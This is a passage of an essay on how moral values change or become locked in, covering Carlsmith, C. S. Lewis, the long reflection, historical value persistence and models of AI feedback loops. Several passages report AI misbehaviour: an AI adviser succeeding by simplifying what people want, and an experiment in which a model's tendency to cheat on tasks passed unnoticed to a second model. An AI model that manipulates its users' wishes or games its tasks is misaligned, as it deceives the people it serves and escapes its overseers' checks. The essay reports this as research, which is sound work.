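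Endorsement at every step also doesn't guarantee that the first generation would accept the result. Suppose each generation keeps 95 per cent of the values it inherits, drops the rest at random and approves of the change. A given value then has about an 8 per cent chance of surviving fifty generations. People who care only that each generation approves of its own changes can accept this, but anyone who fears drift will want the starting values to keep some influence over later ones and will have to say how much.

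Freedom from manipulation is easier to check. Carlsmith looks at whether people consented to an interaction that might change their values, whether they understood what it involved, and whether they were free to leave. He is happy for others to offer him thought experiments in the hope of changing his moral views, but he would object strongly if they altered his neurons directly to produce the same change. However, this test does little to protect people from drift, because a value can vanish without manipulation, as duties to the lineage largely did.

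Responsiveness to reasons comes closest to what defenders of revision want. Anna's change of mind is responsive to reasons if she would have gone on eating meat had the arguments been bad, but not if a pill would have given her the same conviction whatever the arguments. It is hard to say what counts as a good reason for a final value, and Carlsmith thinks this is a real problem for people who deny that there are objective moral truths. They can easily explain how to show someone what follows from her own values, but it is less clear how they could argue her into a new final value without simply reshaping her mind to match theirs.

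An illegitimate change can still be justified. Carlsmith imagines a Nazi about to shoot five children, whom a bystander can stop only with a dart that will permanently make him kind. The Nazi would not consent to this even on reflection. Carlsmith thinks the bystander may fire, and should prefer the dart to a bullet. The attack on the children justifies the dart, which would not be justified against a peaceful neighbour who wanted to stack boxes of paperclips in her garden.

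### When the adviser can change what people want

AI systems that try to give people what they want make these tests more urgent. If such a system can also influence what people want, it can succeed by making their wishes simpler and easier to satisfy. Everyone would be content afterwards, and the system would appear successful in surveys.

Designers could forbid the worst methods of influence, such as lying, terror and addiction, because these do visible damage. But they could hardly forbid all influence, since a capable AI changes people's work, friendships and reading just by being there, and nobody can observe the society that would have existed without it. Telling the system to follow the values people held just before it arrived would give it little guidance on the questions that mattered most, such as uploaded minds or redesigned children, because those people had barely thought about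 them.

Values can also narrow without anyone intending it. The philosopher Thi Nguyen describes "value collapse", in which people replace a rich value with a simple measure and stop noticing what the measure leaves out. A school that cares about wisdom and curiosity may come to care about grades instead. Suppose an employer asks an AI system to screen job applicants by a list of criteria. A human screener might meet an unusual applicant and realise that the list was missing something. A system that applies the list perfectly will reject that applicant, so the employer may never learn what else it wanted and has less chance to revise the criteria.

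Locking in the criteria does harm even if they are good, because people can no longer improve them. Preventing a legitimate change in someone's values can wrong her as much as manipulating her, since both take away her say in what kind of person she becomes. The philosopher John Rawls asked what society people would design if they didn't know what place they would have in it. Few would choose one that could stop them from ever caring about something new.

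### Lewis and the conditioners

C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, thought that shaping later people's values could amount to ruling them. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he argues that each new power over nature also gives some people power over others, including those who come later. He imagines that one generation, in the hundredth century, eventually masters human nature itself and can decide what everyone after it will want. Only a small minority of that generation, whom he calls the conditioners, would hold this power, so the result would be "the rule of a few hundreds of men over billions upon billions of men". Later generations would have wonderful machines, but the conditioners would already have decided how those generations would use them.

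Parents and teachers have always tried to shape the young, and Lewis thinks they did so legitimately when they passed on a moral law that they believed bound them too. He calls this law the Tao and thinks cultures everywhere have recognised it. A Roman father who teaches his son that it is noble to die for one's country, and believes it himself, is sharing what he takes to be the truth. If he doesn't believe it but teaches it because patriotic sons are useful, he is treating the boy as a poultry-keeper treats chickens. Conditioners who think values are only natural facts would have no law above them, and Lewis concludes that they could act only on their own impulses.

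Carlsmith takes the warning seriously because many people expect AI to give someone this kind of power, possibly soon. He thinks Lewis has shown at most that life would be worse without the Tao, which is no evidence that the Tao exists. Lewis also gives no advice to people who conclude that there is no Tao. And if influence without the Tao is tyranny, Lewis's argument applies to parents as well as conditioners, because parents who doubt the Tao are tyrants whenever they teach a child to share. A small child has no settled values to consult, so her parents have to help create some.

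Carlsmith's main reply is that changing a person is different from deciding who will exist. Alice cares only about paperclips, and Bob loves joy and beauty. Breaking into Alice's house and rewiring her brain until she resembles Bob would wrong her. Creating Bob when one could have created Alice doesn't override anyone's wishes in that way, and Bob is glad to exist. The fact that his maker foresaw what he would choose doesn't make him a slave. He can think for as long as he likes and act on what he loves, just as he could if he had the same character by chance.

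Carlsmith also rejects the idea that people who can rewrite their values have nothing left to judge by. They can ask whether to stop loving joy and start loving cruelty, and answer no, because they love joy. Lewis would object that this uses the love of joy to judge itself. Carlsmith answers that someone without a Tao has to judge by the values she already has, and that she was already doing so before she had the power to change herself.

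These replies show that shaping the future needn't be tyranny, but they permit some things that look very much like it. A dictator could fill the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. He would violate no existing mind, and every copy would be glad to exist. Carlsmith counts this as tyranny and admits that his distinction doesn't settle which kinds of influence are acceptable. The distinction also does less to justify AI training than developers might hope, because training repeatedly adjusts a system that already exists. If the system came to have wishes that mattered morally, including a wish to stay as it was, further training would be more like rewiring Alice than creating Bob.

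Lewis's point about numbers also holds. Carlsmith grants that if one generation decided for all later ones, even a worldwide democratic decision would involve only a tiny fraction of the people it affected. Spreading the decision over many generations would help, which may be the best argument for a long reflection. But the people who design the reflection would still choose its rules without asking anyone born later.

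If people with scruples about shaping later values hold back, chance, natural selection and less scrupulous people will shape those values instead. Carlsmith sees no reason in principle to prefer those influences, although he thinks stepping back is often wise.

### Would reflection lead people to agree?

If reflection led everyone to the same values, it would matter much less who took part or who set the rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* how far future decision-makers will converge on moral views that are widely shared, accurate and motivating. Accuracy and motivation matter as well as agreement, because people can agree on a mistake, or see what is right and prefer to do something else. The decision-makers must also be able to act on their conclusions. MacAskill and Moorhouse also ask how much groups that still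 disagree could achieve through compromise and trade.

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If people can detect these truths, careful thinkers who start from different views should move towards them, much as astronomers with different telescopes come to agree on a star's distance. Carlsmith thinks the strongest objection to realism is the difficulty of explaining how anyone detects moral truths, but he points out that mathematics and consciousness raise similar puzzles, and few people conclude that there are no truths to find there. He leans towards anti-realism but isn't sure of it, and he wants our civilisation to be able to notice if realism is true. Someone who doubts realism can therefore still worry about fixing values too soon.

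Anti-realists think no moral truth exists apart from what people value, or would value after reflection. On that view, whether people converge depends on their psychology. Shared biology should help them converge, but the small accidents that Carlsmith thinks settle people's inner conflicts could lead them to different values. If two groups began with nearly the same values, reflected well and ended with very different ones, an anti-realist might have to say that neither had made a mistake. A long reflection would then produce several final answers, and Ord's search for a reconciliation would become its main task.

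A reflecting society could test this by dividing people into groups that had no contact with one another, giving them the same evidence and arguments in different orders, and comparing their conclusions after some decades. If the groups disagreed, adopting any one group's answer would lock in a conclusion reached by accident. If they agreed, the order of the arguments probably hadn't decided the outcome, although the groups might still share a human bias. AI systems could form more groups, but these wouldn't be very independent if the systems had all learned from the same human writing.

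Agreement in the world at large is weaker evidence of where reflection leads, because people also agree by copying one another. If the world's elites have merged into one culture, as Hanson thinks, their shared opinions may come more from talking to one another than from reflection.

### How many kinds of people should take part

If nobody knows in advance which values are mistaken, it helps if some people hold unusual ones. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) describes a draft paper in which Nguyen and Olivia Bailey argue that society benefits when some people develop strange moral visions. Most of these visions will be wrong, but later generations may recognise a few as advances.

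Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (April 2026) examines how many people would need to hold power for reflection to go well. Someone who seized control of the world alone might hear only from AI systems and subordinates who flattered him. Sharing power with tens or hundreds of people who disagreed with him, and whom he could not dismiss, would give him most of the benefit of being challenged. A larger group would make it more likely that someone in it would champion a rare but important insight.

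Many of these champions might be unnecessary if a few people had AI systems make the best case for every known set of values and invent millions of new ones. Forethought guesses that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 people would do this. At 1 in 10, a group of 30 rulers has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one such person. At 1 in 10,000, a group of 30 has a 0.3 per cent chance and a group of 10,000 has a 63 per cent chance.

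Larger groups are also more likely to include someone who wants to destroy things. This matters if one person could ruin the future alone, which Forethought thinks rather unlikely. Its simple models of reflection, trade and this danger suggest that the best number of people in power is between 10,000 and a million. The models assume that these people differ as much as people picked at random, but members of a small group that took power together would probably be much more alike. The figures also rest heavily on guesses and leave out fairness and legitimacy. Forethought's best guess is that the right number is higher than the models suggest. It is more confident that a takeover by a small group would be especially harmful.

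### Hanson's and Dai's objections

All of these plans assume that thinking and arguing can change values for the better. If Hanson is right that reason does little to drive changes in norms, then over a thousand years of reflection values might change only as fashions do, even if the justifications for them became better written. Supporters can reply that people rarely argue under good conditions, and that a society could protect dissenters and reward people who change their minds for good reasons. But the society would have to develop those habits first, and by Hanson's account they would also be norms, subject to the same drift.

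His other objection, that a power able to run a long reflection could impose permanent values of its own, is harder to answer. That power would have to stop everyone everywhere, perhaps for centuries, from taking irreversible steps such as launching probes that nobody can recall or building an AI with fixed goals. Dividing the power among rivals would make it harder for any of them to freeze their own values, but it would also make the ban harder to enforce.

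Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, fears that the public could end the reflection even if its guardians behaved well. He imagines a long period in which humanity knows how to build AGI but holds off while it works out its values. During that time, a movement like China's Cultural Revolution might spread across the world and promote a few virtues at the expense of all the others. Society would then be strongly tempted to build a superintelligent AI at once and give it the movement's values, even if hurrying made the project more dangerous.

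Someone replied to Dai that such movements burn out and longer moral trends then resume. That has been some comfort in the past, but a movement that could make its values permanent would only need to last long enough to build the machine. Dai added that other technologies invented during the reflection might also stop such movements from fading as they used to. Even a 1 per cent chance per decade that such a movement would end the reflection would leave it only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years.

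The danger therefore grows the longer the reflection lasts, while the benefits Ord hopes for may take a long time. Dai doubted that a long reflection would ever happen. He still thought it might be worth pushing for, because he was also pessimistic about the more direct ways of building an AGI that shared human values.

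## How fast values have changed, and what AI may do to the pace

A reflection lasting centuries would need some values to change and others, such as tolerance of dissent, to stay stable. Whether that is realistic depends on how fast values normally change and what changes them. Some hatreds have lasted six hundred years in the same small towns, while some moral views have reversed in about two decades.

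### Six centuries in German towns

When the plague reached Germany in 1348, many Christians accused Jews of poisoning the wells. Hundreds of towns had Jewish communities, and many, but not all, murdered their Jews. In *Persecution Perpetuated*, the economists Voigtländer and Voth (2012) asked whether the towns that did so were more hostile to Jews after the First World War. Their main sample has 325 places with a Jewish community in both periods and clear evidence about what happened during the plague.

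In the 1920s, attacks on Jews were six times as likely in towns where residents had killed Jews in the fourteenth century as in towns where they had not. The Nazi Party's share of the vote in 1928 was 1.5 times as high in the towns with a history of such killings. People in those towns also wrote more letters to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer* and attacked more synagogues in 1938, and the Nazi state deported a larger share of their Jewish neighbours. The link remained when Voigtländer and Voth accounted for economic, geographical and institutional differences between the towns. It held even in areas where hardly any Jews had lived for centuries, so residents can't simply have been reacting to people they knew.

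Parents probably passed the hostility on to their children, and local customs helped. Passion plays accused Jews of killing God, and churches displayed insulting carvings of them. The Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated its 1337 attack on Jews every year until 1968. Old values seem to last longest where few newcomers arrive. Most of the towns were small, and outsiders seldom moved there or married residents. The link was much weaker in trading cities, such as those of the Hanseatic League in northern Germany, and in cities that grew quickly after 1750.

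The study measures differences between towns, which can persist even if every town becomes more tolerant or more hostile at the same time. Some of the differences were also small in absolute terms, since the Nazi Party won only 2.6 per cent of the national vote in 1928. Voigtländer and Voth also can't distinguish hatred of Jews from hatred of minorities in general, because Jews were Germany's largest minority in both periods.

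These towns kept their prejudice without writing it into law, and written rules have often not lasted as long. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), the political scientists Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied the constitutions of independent states since 1789 and found that they had lasted about 17 years on average. Constitutions tended to last longer if they were detailed, if many groups had helped to make them, and if they were fairly easy to amend. The link with amendment is a problem for anyone who wants to fix values by law, because a constitution that survives by being amended may not preserve what its founders cared about. The US Constitution, the oldest national constitution still in use, permitted slavery for its first 76 years, until it was amended.

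### Reversals within a generation

American opinion on same-sex marriage changed much faster than German antisemitism. According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), the share of American adults who thought same-sex marriage should be legal rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 71 per cent in 2022 and 2023, and has since fallen to 65 per cent.

Axios' *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (2026) reports that the latest figure comes from telephone interviews with 1,001 adults in May 2026, with a margin of error of 4 points either way. A six-point fall between two polls of that size is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce. However, support has edged down every year since 2023, and the share of Americans who consider gay and lesbian relations morally acceptable has also fallen, from 71 per cent in 2022 to 62 per cent.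 Most of the decline is among Republicans, whose support for same-sex marriage dropped from 55 per cent in 2022 to 37 per cent, while Democrats' support stayed at 87 per cent. Evidently, a value can spread for 25 years and then lose support in one part of a society within four years.

Countries' values have tended to diverge, even as countries have become richer and better connected. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed answers to 40 questions from the World Values Survey, which has polled people in dozens of countries since 1981. For each question, they averaged the answers within each country and measured the spread of those averages, which grew over time on 27 of the 40 questions. The median correlation between time and spread was 0.28, a modest trend. Values related to tolerance and self-expression diverged most, especially between rich Western countries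 and the rest of the world, although neighbouring countries became more alike.

Countries' values can grow apart even while moving in the same direction. The political scientist Christian Welzel studied "emancipative values", which stress freedom of choice and equal opportunity. The review *Cultures and Persons* reports his finding that these values had risen in almost every country surveyed, but fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. Across 49 countries, growing wealth predicted a later rise in these values, and a rise in them also predicted growing wealth. Welzel had to estimate some early scores by projecting later trends backwards, so part of that history is assumed.

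These surveys fit poorly with Hanson's view that the world is merging into a single culture. He could reply that he is mainly talking about elites, and that national averages don't show whether a judge in Lagos now thinks more like a judge in London.

### Changing minds and changing generations

Sociologists have two main explanations of how a population's values change. One is active updating, in which people change their views throughout life in response to the news and arguments around them. The other is settled dispositions, in which people form their outlook when young and mostly keep it, so the population's values change as one generation replaces another. In *Cohorts and Cultural Change*, Vaisey (2023) connects settled dispositions with an idea from the physicist Max Planck, usually misquoted as "science advances one funeral at a time."

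A single survey can't separate the effects of ageing and upbringing. If 70-year-olds are more conservative than 30-year-olds, ageing may have made them so, or they may have grown up in a more conservative time. Repeating the survey with new people doesn't fully solve the problem. The survey year and a person's age determine when she was born, so researchers have only two independent facts to separate the effects of age, current events and upbringing.

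Kiley and Vaisey's *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020) instead uses repeated interviews with the same people. The General Social Survey, a long-running American study, interviewed groups of people three times, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. Suppose a woman approves of something in the first interview and disapproves in the second. If she has changed her mind, her second answer should predict her third better than her first does. If she has a settled view and occasionally gives a stray answer, both answers should predict the third equally well.

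Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour. The results were mixed but overall fitted settled dispositions somewhat better. Much of the apparent change was temporary or came from careless answers. Lasting change was more common among young people. It was also more common on prominent public issues and in visible behaviour than in private attitudes.

Four years is a short time to look for lasting change, though. Someone whose outlook shifts gradually between the ages of 30 and 60 would change very little between interviews. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used six panels that followed people for much longer. He argues that early experience has a strong influence but that adults can still change, particularly after major life transitions.

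Many adults must have changed their minds about same-sex marriage. If people spend about 60 years as adults, roughly 43 per cent of the adult population is replaced in 26 years. If 15 per cent of those who died supported same-sex marriage, 80 per cent of the new adults did, and nobody else changed their view, support would have risen from 27 per cent to about 55 per cent. Replacement alone could have brought support close to 71 per cent only if everyone who died had been an opponent and every new adult a supporter. The recent fall in support among Republicans is also too quick for replacement to explain, although some of it may come from supporters leaving the party and opponents joining it.

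### What longer lives would do

If people lived much longer, new generations would replace old ones more slowly. If 20 per cent of existing adults in a population of constant size accept a new moral claim, 80 per cent of each new generation accept it, and nobody changes their mind, the claim gains a majority after 30 years when adult lives last 60 years, and after 300 years when they last 600.

The delay would probably be longer than this suggests, because older people tend to hold more property and more senior posts. Also, if few people die, few children can be born unless the population keeps growing, so each new generation would have a small share of the vote for a very long time.

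Longer lives would have less effect on changes that spread by persuasion, though the effect depends largely on why young people are more open to such changes. If ageing brains become rigid, medicine that prevented ageing might keep people flexible for centuries. If people stop changing because they have settled into a career, a marriage and a circle of friends, a longer life might include more transitions, and Lersch finds that adults change after these. But if people hold on to what they learned first, long lives would preserve the values of whoever was alive when the treatment arrived. Nobody has lived for centuries, so researchers can only use evidence from lives of about 80 years.

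### Was the end of slavery inevitable?

We can't tell from the rate of a change whether it would have happened anyway. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill uses the abolition of slavery to argue that large moral changes can depend on who happens to campaign for them and when. Slavery had existed for thousands of years in societies worldwide, and its end looks like the progress that people expect from history. If abolition depended on luck, other values that now seem secure may be just as accidental.

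MacAskill relies on historians, above all Christopher Leslie Brown, whose *Moral Capital* (2006) examines the beginnings of the British antislavery movement. Many people in eighteenth-century Britain disliked slavery but did nothing about it. Brown argues that it took unusual circumstances to turn this dislike into a campaign. Quakers had spent decades persuading one another to give up slaveholding, and the loss of the American colonies gave British people a reason to prove their country's virtue. On this account, the movement might have come much later or not at all without these circumstances.

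The main rival explanation is economic. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery once the West Indian plantations had lost their importance to its economy. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the plantations were still thriving when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. In the 1830s the government also paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation, about 40 per cent of its annual spending. MacAskill takes this as evidence that abolition went against Britain's economic interests, and he thinks an industrial world with widespread slavery could have come about.

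The philosopher Joshua Cohen defends a different kind of inevitability in *The Arc of the Moral Universe* (1997), arguing that slavery's injustice helped to destroy it. Enslaved people had strong reasons to resist, whatever their owners told them, and a system that needs constant force is vulnerable to rivals and to moral criticism. In Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, enslaved people began a revolt in 1791 that ended slavery there before Britain banned the slave trade. Cohen's argument doesn't depend on what a few Quakers did, but it has to explain why slavery survived thousands of years of resistance.

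Britain legislated to end slavery in most of its colonies in 1833, France ended it for good in 1848, the United States in 1865 and Brazil in 1888. These events weren't independent, so their dates are weaker evidence for a common cause than they first appear. Britain used its navy and its treaties to press other countries to give up the slave trade, and campaigners copied one another across borders. Without the British movement, several of the other abolitions might not have happened.

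Brown and Cohen could both be partly right, because a change can depend on luck in any given decade and still be likely over several centuries. If a successful abolition movement had had a 5 per cent chance of starting somewhere each decade, the chance of one starting within 200 years would have been 64 per cent, leaving a 36 per cent chance that slavery would still have been legal. We can't work out the real figure from the historical evidence. But even people who think abolition was bound to come should care about the timing, since a society that had locked in its values in 1700 would have kept slavery.

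### How AI could feed people's views back to them

Rulers who wanted to stop moral change would need the loyal machines and guarded copies that *AGI and Lock-in* describes. AI could also slow moral change without anyone intending it. A language model is trained on what people have written and which answers they prefer. Millions of people then consult it, adopt some of the views in its answers, and write things that developers use to train the next model. People may take answers that agree with them as independent support for their opinions, when those answers partly reflect the same opinions in the training data.

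*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) works out when such a loop would trap a population in a false belief. In its model, people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person takes a new measurement at every step, with some random error, and also hears an estimate from an AI, which combines everyone's latest estimates. Nobody talks to anyone else. Each person treats the AI's estimate as new evidence, although it already includes her own estimate, so she counts her own evidence twice. The AI picks up her inflated confidence and passes it on to everybody.

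The outcome depends on one quantity:

number of people × the AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI

Trust here is the weight one party gives to another's stated confidence. A trust of 1 means taking it at face value, and 0.1 means counting it for a tenth as much. If the product is 1 or less, everyone's estimate eventually approaches the truth. If it is more than 1, the borrowed confidence grows with every trip around the loop. At 1.1, it grows about 14,000-fold in 100 trips. New measurements still arrive at a steady rate, so they soon count for almost nothing by comparison, and the group becomes certain of an estimate it formed early on.

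With 100 people, lock-in requires trust to exceed only 0.1 in each direction. But Qiu and colleagues point out that large populations don't automatically lock in, because people give less weight to each person in a larger group. For example, a poll of five million strangers may influence someone less than a talk with five friends.

The theorem proves that the group will miss the exact truth but gives no estimate of the error. If 100 people with independent errors each take one measurement before the loop takes over, their average will typically be off by only a tenth of one person's error, so the group could be certain and very nearly right. The danger is much greater if the early errors are all in the same direction, as they are when a whole society shares a prejudice. Errors in moral opinions are often shared in this way. People who doubt that moral questions have true answers can treat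 the model's unknown number as the view people would reach if they learned from their own experience.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The same model played an expert who read everyone's opinions and summarized them for the group, and the simulated people revised their views in response. The four topics included whether falling populations are good for future generations and whether the US judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier. Another model scored every opinion from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the group converged on an extreme view, near 0.1 or 0.9.

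On the question about Ginsburg, the simulated group's average rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9. A loop that only repeated people's views back to them should have kept the average near the middle, so the language model probably added a tendency of its own, and the simulation doesn't simply illustrate the equations. All 100 simulated people were copies of one model, were instructed how far to trust the expert, and received no new evidence from outside.

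### Looking for the loop in real conversations

The third part of the study used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. Qiu and colleagues removed nearly 98,000 conversations that looked automated. They extracted the concepts people mentioned, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and picked out those about morality, politics or religion. Their measure of diversity is 1 if the concepts in a set of messages are unrelated and 0 if they are identical.

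If the loop is real, people's messages should become less diverse over time. Messages about values became less diverse among GPT-4 users but more diverse among GPT-3.5 users.

The loop should also strengthen whenever a newer model, trained on more recent human writing, replaces an older one. The data covered three such replacements, and on the main measure the trend in diversity bent downwards at all three. An abrupt bend is stronger evidence of the models' influence than a gradual decline, because most other influences on what people write change smoothly. Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1 per cent of users and allowed for differences between individuals. All six of their measures suggested a loss of diversity after new versions arrived, but only two were statistically significant.

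They call this early evidence and say they don't know why diversity fell. A new version may attract more requests of one kind because it is better at certain tasks. A more basic problem is that the measure records which subjects people raise, not their values. People may disagree completely about a subject they all raise, such as abortion, or share the same values while asking about different things. A narrower range of topics is therefore at best an early sign that values are converging.

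### A personal assistant that remembers who you were

A shared model might make everyone more alike, while a personal assistant that knows its user well could keep her as she used to be. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind model the second possibility in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. Every person in their model has an assistant, and three things can change: the person's values *V*, the assistant's picture of those values *M*, and the values that would best suit current conditions *E*.

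At each step, the assistant moves its picture a fraction *λ* of the way towards what the person values now. The person moves a fraction *α* towards the assistant's picture, because she relies on it and finds it convincing, and a fraction *w* towards the values that suit her circumstances, because she learns from experience:

change in *M* = *λ*(*V* − *M*)

change in *V* = *α*(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

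The full version adds random exploration and a pull towards the person's friends. Tomašev and colleagues call *α* "alignment strength", but it measures how much influence the assistant has over its user.

Suppose conditions change at a steady speed *v*. After a while, everything moves at that speed, with the assistant's picture trailing behind the person and the person trailing behind the conditions. For the picture to keep up, *λ*(*V* − *M*) must equal *v*, so it trails the person by *v*/*λ*. The assistant therefore holds her back by *αv*/*λ* at each step, and her own learning has to make up for that as well as keeping pace. She ends up behind the conditions by

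(*v*/*w*) × (1 + *α*/*λ*)

Without an assistant, the gap would be *v*/*w*. The assistant multiplies it by 1 + *α*/*λ*, so even a strong influence widens the gap only slightly if the assistant updates its picture quickly. The same equations give the effect of a single sudden change in conditions. The table uses the paper's standard value for learning from experience, *w* = 0.05.

| Assistant's influence (*α*) | Speed of updating (*λ*) | Lag behind steady change, compared with no assistant | Part of a sudden change still to be absorbed after 120 steps |
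|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 times | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 times | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 6 times | 37% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 times | 5% |

Tomašev and colleagues also ran simulations, usually with 1,000 simulated people whose values varied along 60 dimensions. In one, after an extreme shock, people under weak influence (0.1) recovered quickly, while those under strong influence (0.5) seemed stuck when the run ended 120 steps later. In another, recovery took much longer when the influence was above 0.25 and the updating speed was below 0.1.

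The paper presents these results as value lock-in, but the basic equations produce only a delay. Its appendix includes a proof that the effect of any one shock eventually dies away as long as all the fractions are above zero. With an influence of 0.5 and an updating speed of 0.1, less than 1 per cent of the shock remains after 600 steps. When conditions keep changing, people's values change just as fast but lag behind. How much this delay matters depends on whether a step stands for a day or a year, which the model doesn't specify.

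### The assumptions that turn delay into lock-in

An assistant that never updates its picture of a user's moral views would permanently anchor the user to old ones, since the lag in the formula grows without limit as the update rate *λ* approaches zero. Real assistants that remember recent conversations probably update much faster than their users' moral views change, so values seem unlikely to get stuck this way.

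People might also come to rely on their assistants for nearly everything they know about the world. In one extension of the model, the assistant's picture of a person's values replaces a share of what she would have learned from experience. If that share is 90 per cent, with the standard settings (*α* and *λ* both 0.1), she falls about 25 times as far behind as she would without an assistant. As the share approaches 100 per cent, the lag again grows without limit.

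A third extension lets society's institutions follow its members' values. If people lag, their laws and schools lag too, which gives people less reason to change. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". Here the pace of change does fall, though change never stops altogether. If institutions respond to people as quickly as people learn from experience, society changes at half the speed of outside conditions even without AI. With the standard settings for the assistant, it changes at a third of that speed, and with an influence of 0.5, at a seventh.

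In the most worrying extension, a developer gives every assistant the same fixed set of values in addition to a picture of its user. If these values pull on the assistant as strongly as the user does, and the other settings are standard, the user's values move at only half the speed of outside conditions, and the gap between the two grows for as long as conditions keep changing in the same direction. The same pull also makes different communities more alike, even if they never meet.

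Several of the paper's conclusions follow from how it defines its terms. Tomašev and colleagues prove that more influence from an AI assistant always leaves people worse off under steady change. But the assistant in their model only looks backwards and never tells its user anything useful about the world, so it could hardly help her adapt. They also discuss flattery, which hides from people how outdated their assistants have become. In the equations, flattery affects only how many tasks people delegate, not how their values change.

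They also measure harm as distance from *E*, which assumes that people ought to adopt whatever values suit their circumstances. But if a society is sliding into persecution, an assistant that reminds people of their earlier values may protect them. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this, and propose an assistant that weakens its influence whenever its user falls behind. Such an assistant would need to know which values she ought to be moving towards, which is the question a reflection is supposed to answer.

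Finally, the model has no births or deaths, so it can't represent children who grow up talking to AI. If Kiley and Vaisey are right that people mostly settle their outlook when young, AI may have its largest effect on those children.

### Whether the models themselves will change

The less often developers revise their models' behaviour, the closer they come to the fixed set of values in that last extension. Developers say they expect to revise it often. OpenAI writes its guidelines for models with the next three months in mind, and Anthropic expects important changes to the document that sets out the values of its model, Claude. But Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* (2026) argues, for four reasons, that today's choices could still shape much more powerful systems.

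First, developers train new models partly on text that older models produced, and dispositions can pass unnoticed from one model to the next. In one experiment, researchers told a model to look for ways to cheat on its tasks, then kept only the reasoning from attempts where it had not cheated. A second model trained on this reasoning still picked up the tendency to cheat. Developers can probably train away a specific bad habit, but Forethought expects general attitudes to be harder to shift.

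The second reason is ordinary caution within companies. Getting lawyers, engineers and executives to agree on new guidelines is slow, and billions of conversations have already exposed the faults of the old ones. Forethought worries most about a period in which AI systems improve one another within weeks. Overworked staff might keep giving each new model the previous model's guidelines, until rules meant for a chatbot govern a system far more intelligent than humans.

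Third, users get attached to how a model behaves, as OpenAI found when it tried to retire GPT-4o, and other companies build software that depends on that behaviour. This applies only to current uses of AI, and the most important uses may not exist yet. Fourth, the public may come to expect certain behaviour. If everyone knows that AI systems don't favour their makers or the government, a company that changed this would attract attention. Forethought thinks such expectations will protect good rules more than bad ones.

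It recommends that companies prepare alternative guidelines and training data in advance, so that they can switch quickly, and that they take special care over "wet cement" moments, when a new use of AI has no settled customs yet. One example is how an assistant should treat people other than its user, such as a seller it is bargaining with. Measures that make good behaviour easier to improve also make it easier to remove, and the rules of a long reflection have the same problem.

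AI can also change people's minds, which works against all of these mechanisms. Tomašev and colleagues cite a study in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. They also cite an experiment in which people who wrote with the help of an opinionated model moved towards its opinions. An AI that produced new arguments, or whose owner wanted to spread a doctrine, could make values change faster than they ever have.

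### What data would settle it

Observational data like WildChat can't show whether AI slows moral change, because people choose which models to use and what to use them for. Qiu and colleagues suggest randomised trials. AI companies could give new versions to some users later than others, and outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for volunteers.

Such a trial should measure values directly by asking people the same moral questions at least three times, as the General Social Survey did. It could assign some people an assistant that remembers their opinions, some an assistant that doesn't, and some no assistant. It would also have to last for years. Support for same-sex marriage rose by about 1.7 percentage points a year between 1996 and 2022. If an assistant halved that pace, a simple comparison of two groups would need about 55,000 people in each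 to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference after one year, but only about 2,200 in each after five years.

Even a trial of that size would test only half of the loop, because all the volunteers would be talking to models trained on everyone's writing. To test the rest, researchers would need separate communities, each with a model that learned only from its own members, and a comparison community whose model had stopped learning from its members. They could then give every community the same new evidence and see which ones changed their views. A community that was only slow to change would catch up as the evidence mounted, while one that had locked in its views would not.

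Teenagers would be the most useful participants because they are still forming their outlook. Researchers could follow those who grow up with AI into middle age, measure how much they differ from their parents and from one another, and compare the results with earlier generations. The first full results would arrive in the 2050s.

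## How people hold sacred values, and how those values give way

Polls can record how many people approve of same-sex marriage, but not what would make any of them give up that view. People hold some values that they say nothing would make them give up. For example, a woman who would move house for a higher salary may refuse to sell her vote at any price. Psychologists call such values "sacred" or "protected". One might expect them to outlast all other values, because their holders won't even discuss trading them.

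### Refusing to trade

Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, trace this refusal to rules about action. People who follow such rules care about their own part in a transaction as well as its results. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, give the example of people who think it wrong to buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would not affect the share price or anyone else's behaviour.

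Rules of this kind can make people insensitive to quantity. Someone who holds forests sacred is likely to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one, which makes sense if she thinks nobody should destroy forests at all. Baron and Spranca also asked people how much they would pay to save endangered species at various chances of success. People who held species sacred adjusted the sum as the chances changed, but less than others did. Bartels and Medin (2007), in *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?*, measured preferences in two ways. One method reproduced the earlier result, but with the other, people with protected values were more sensitive to quantity than people without them. The effect may depend on how researchers ask the question.

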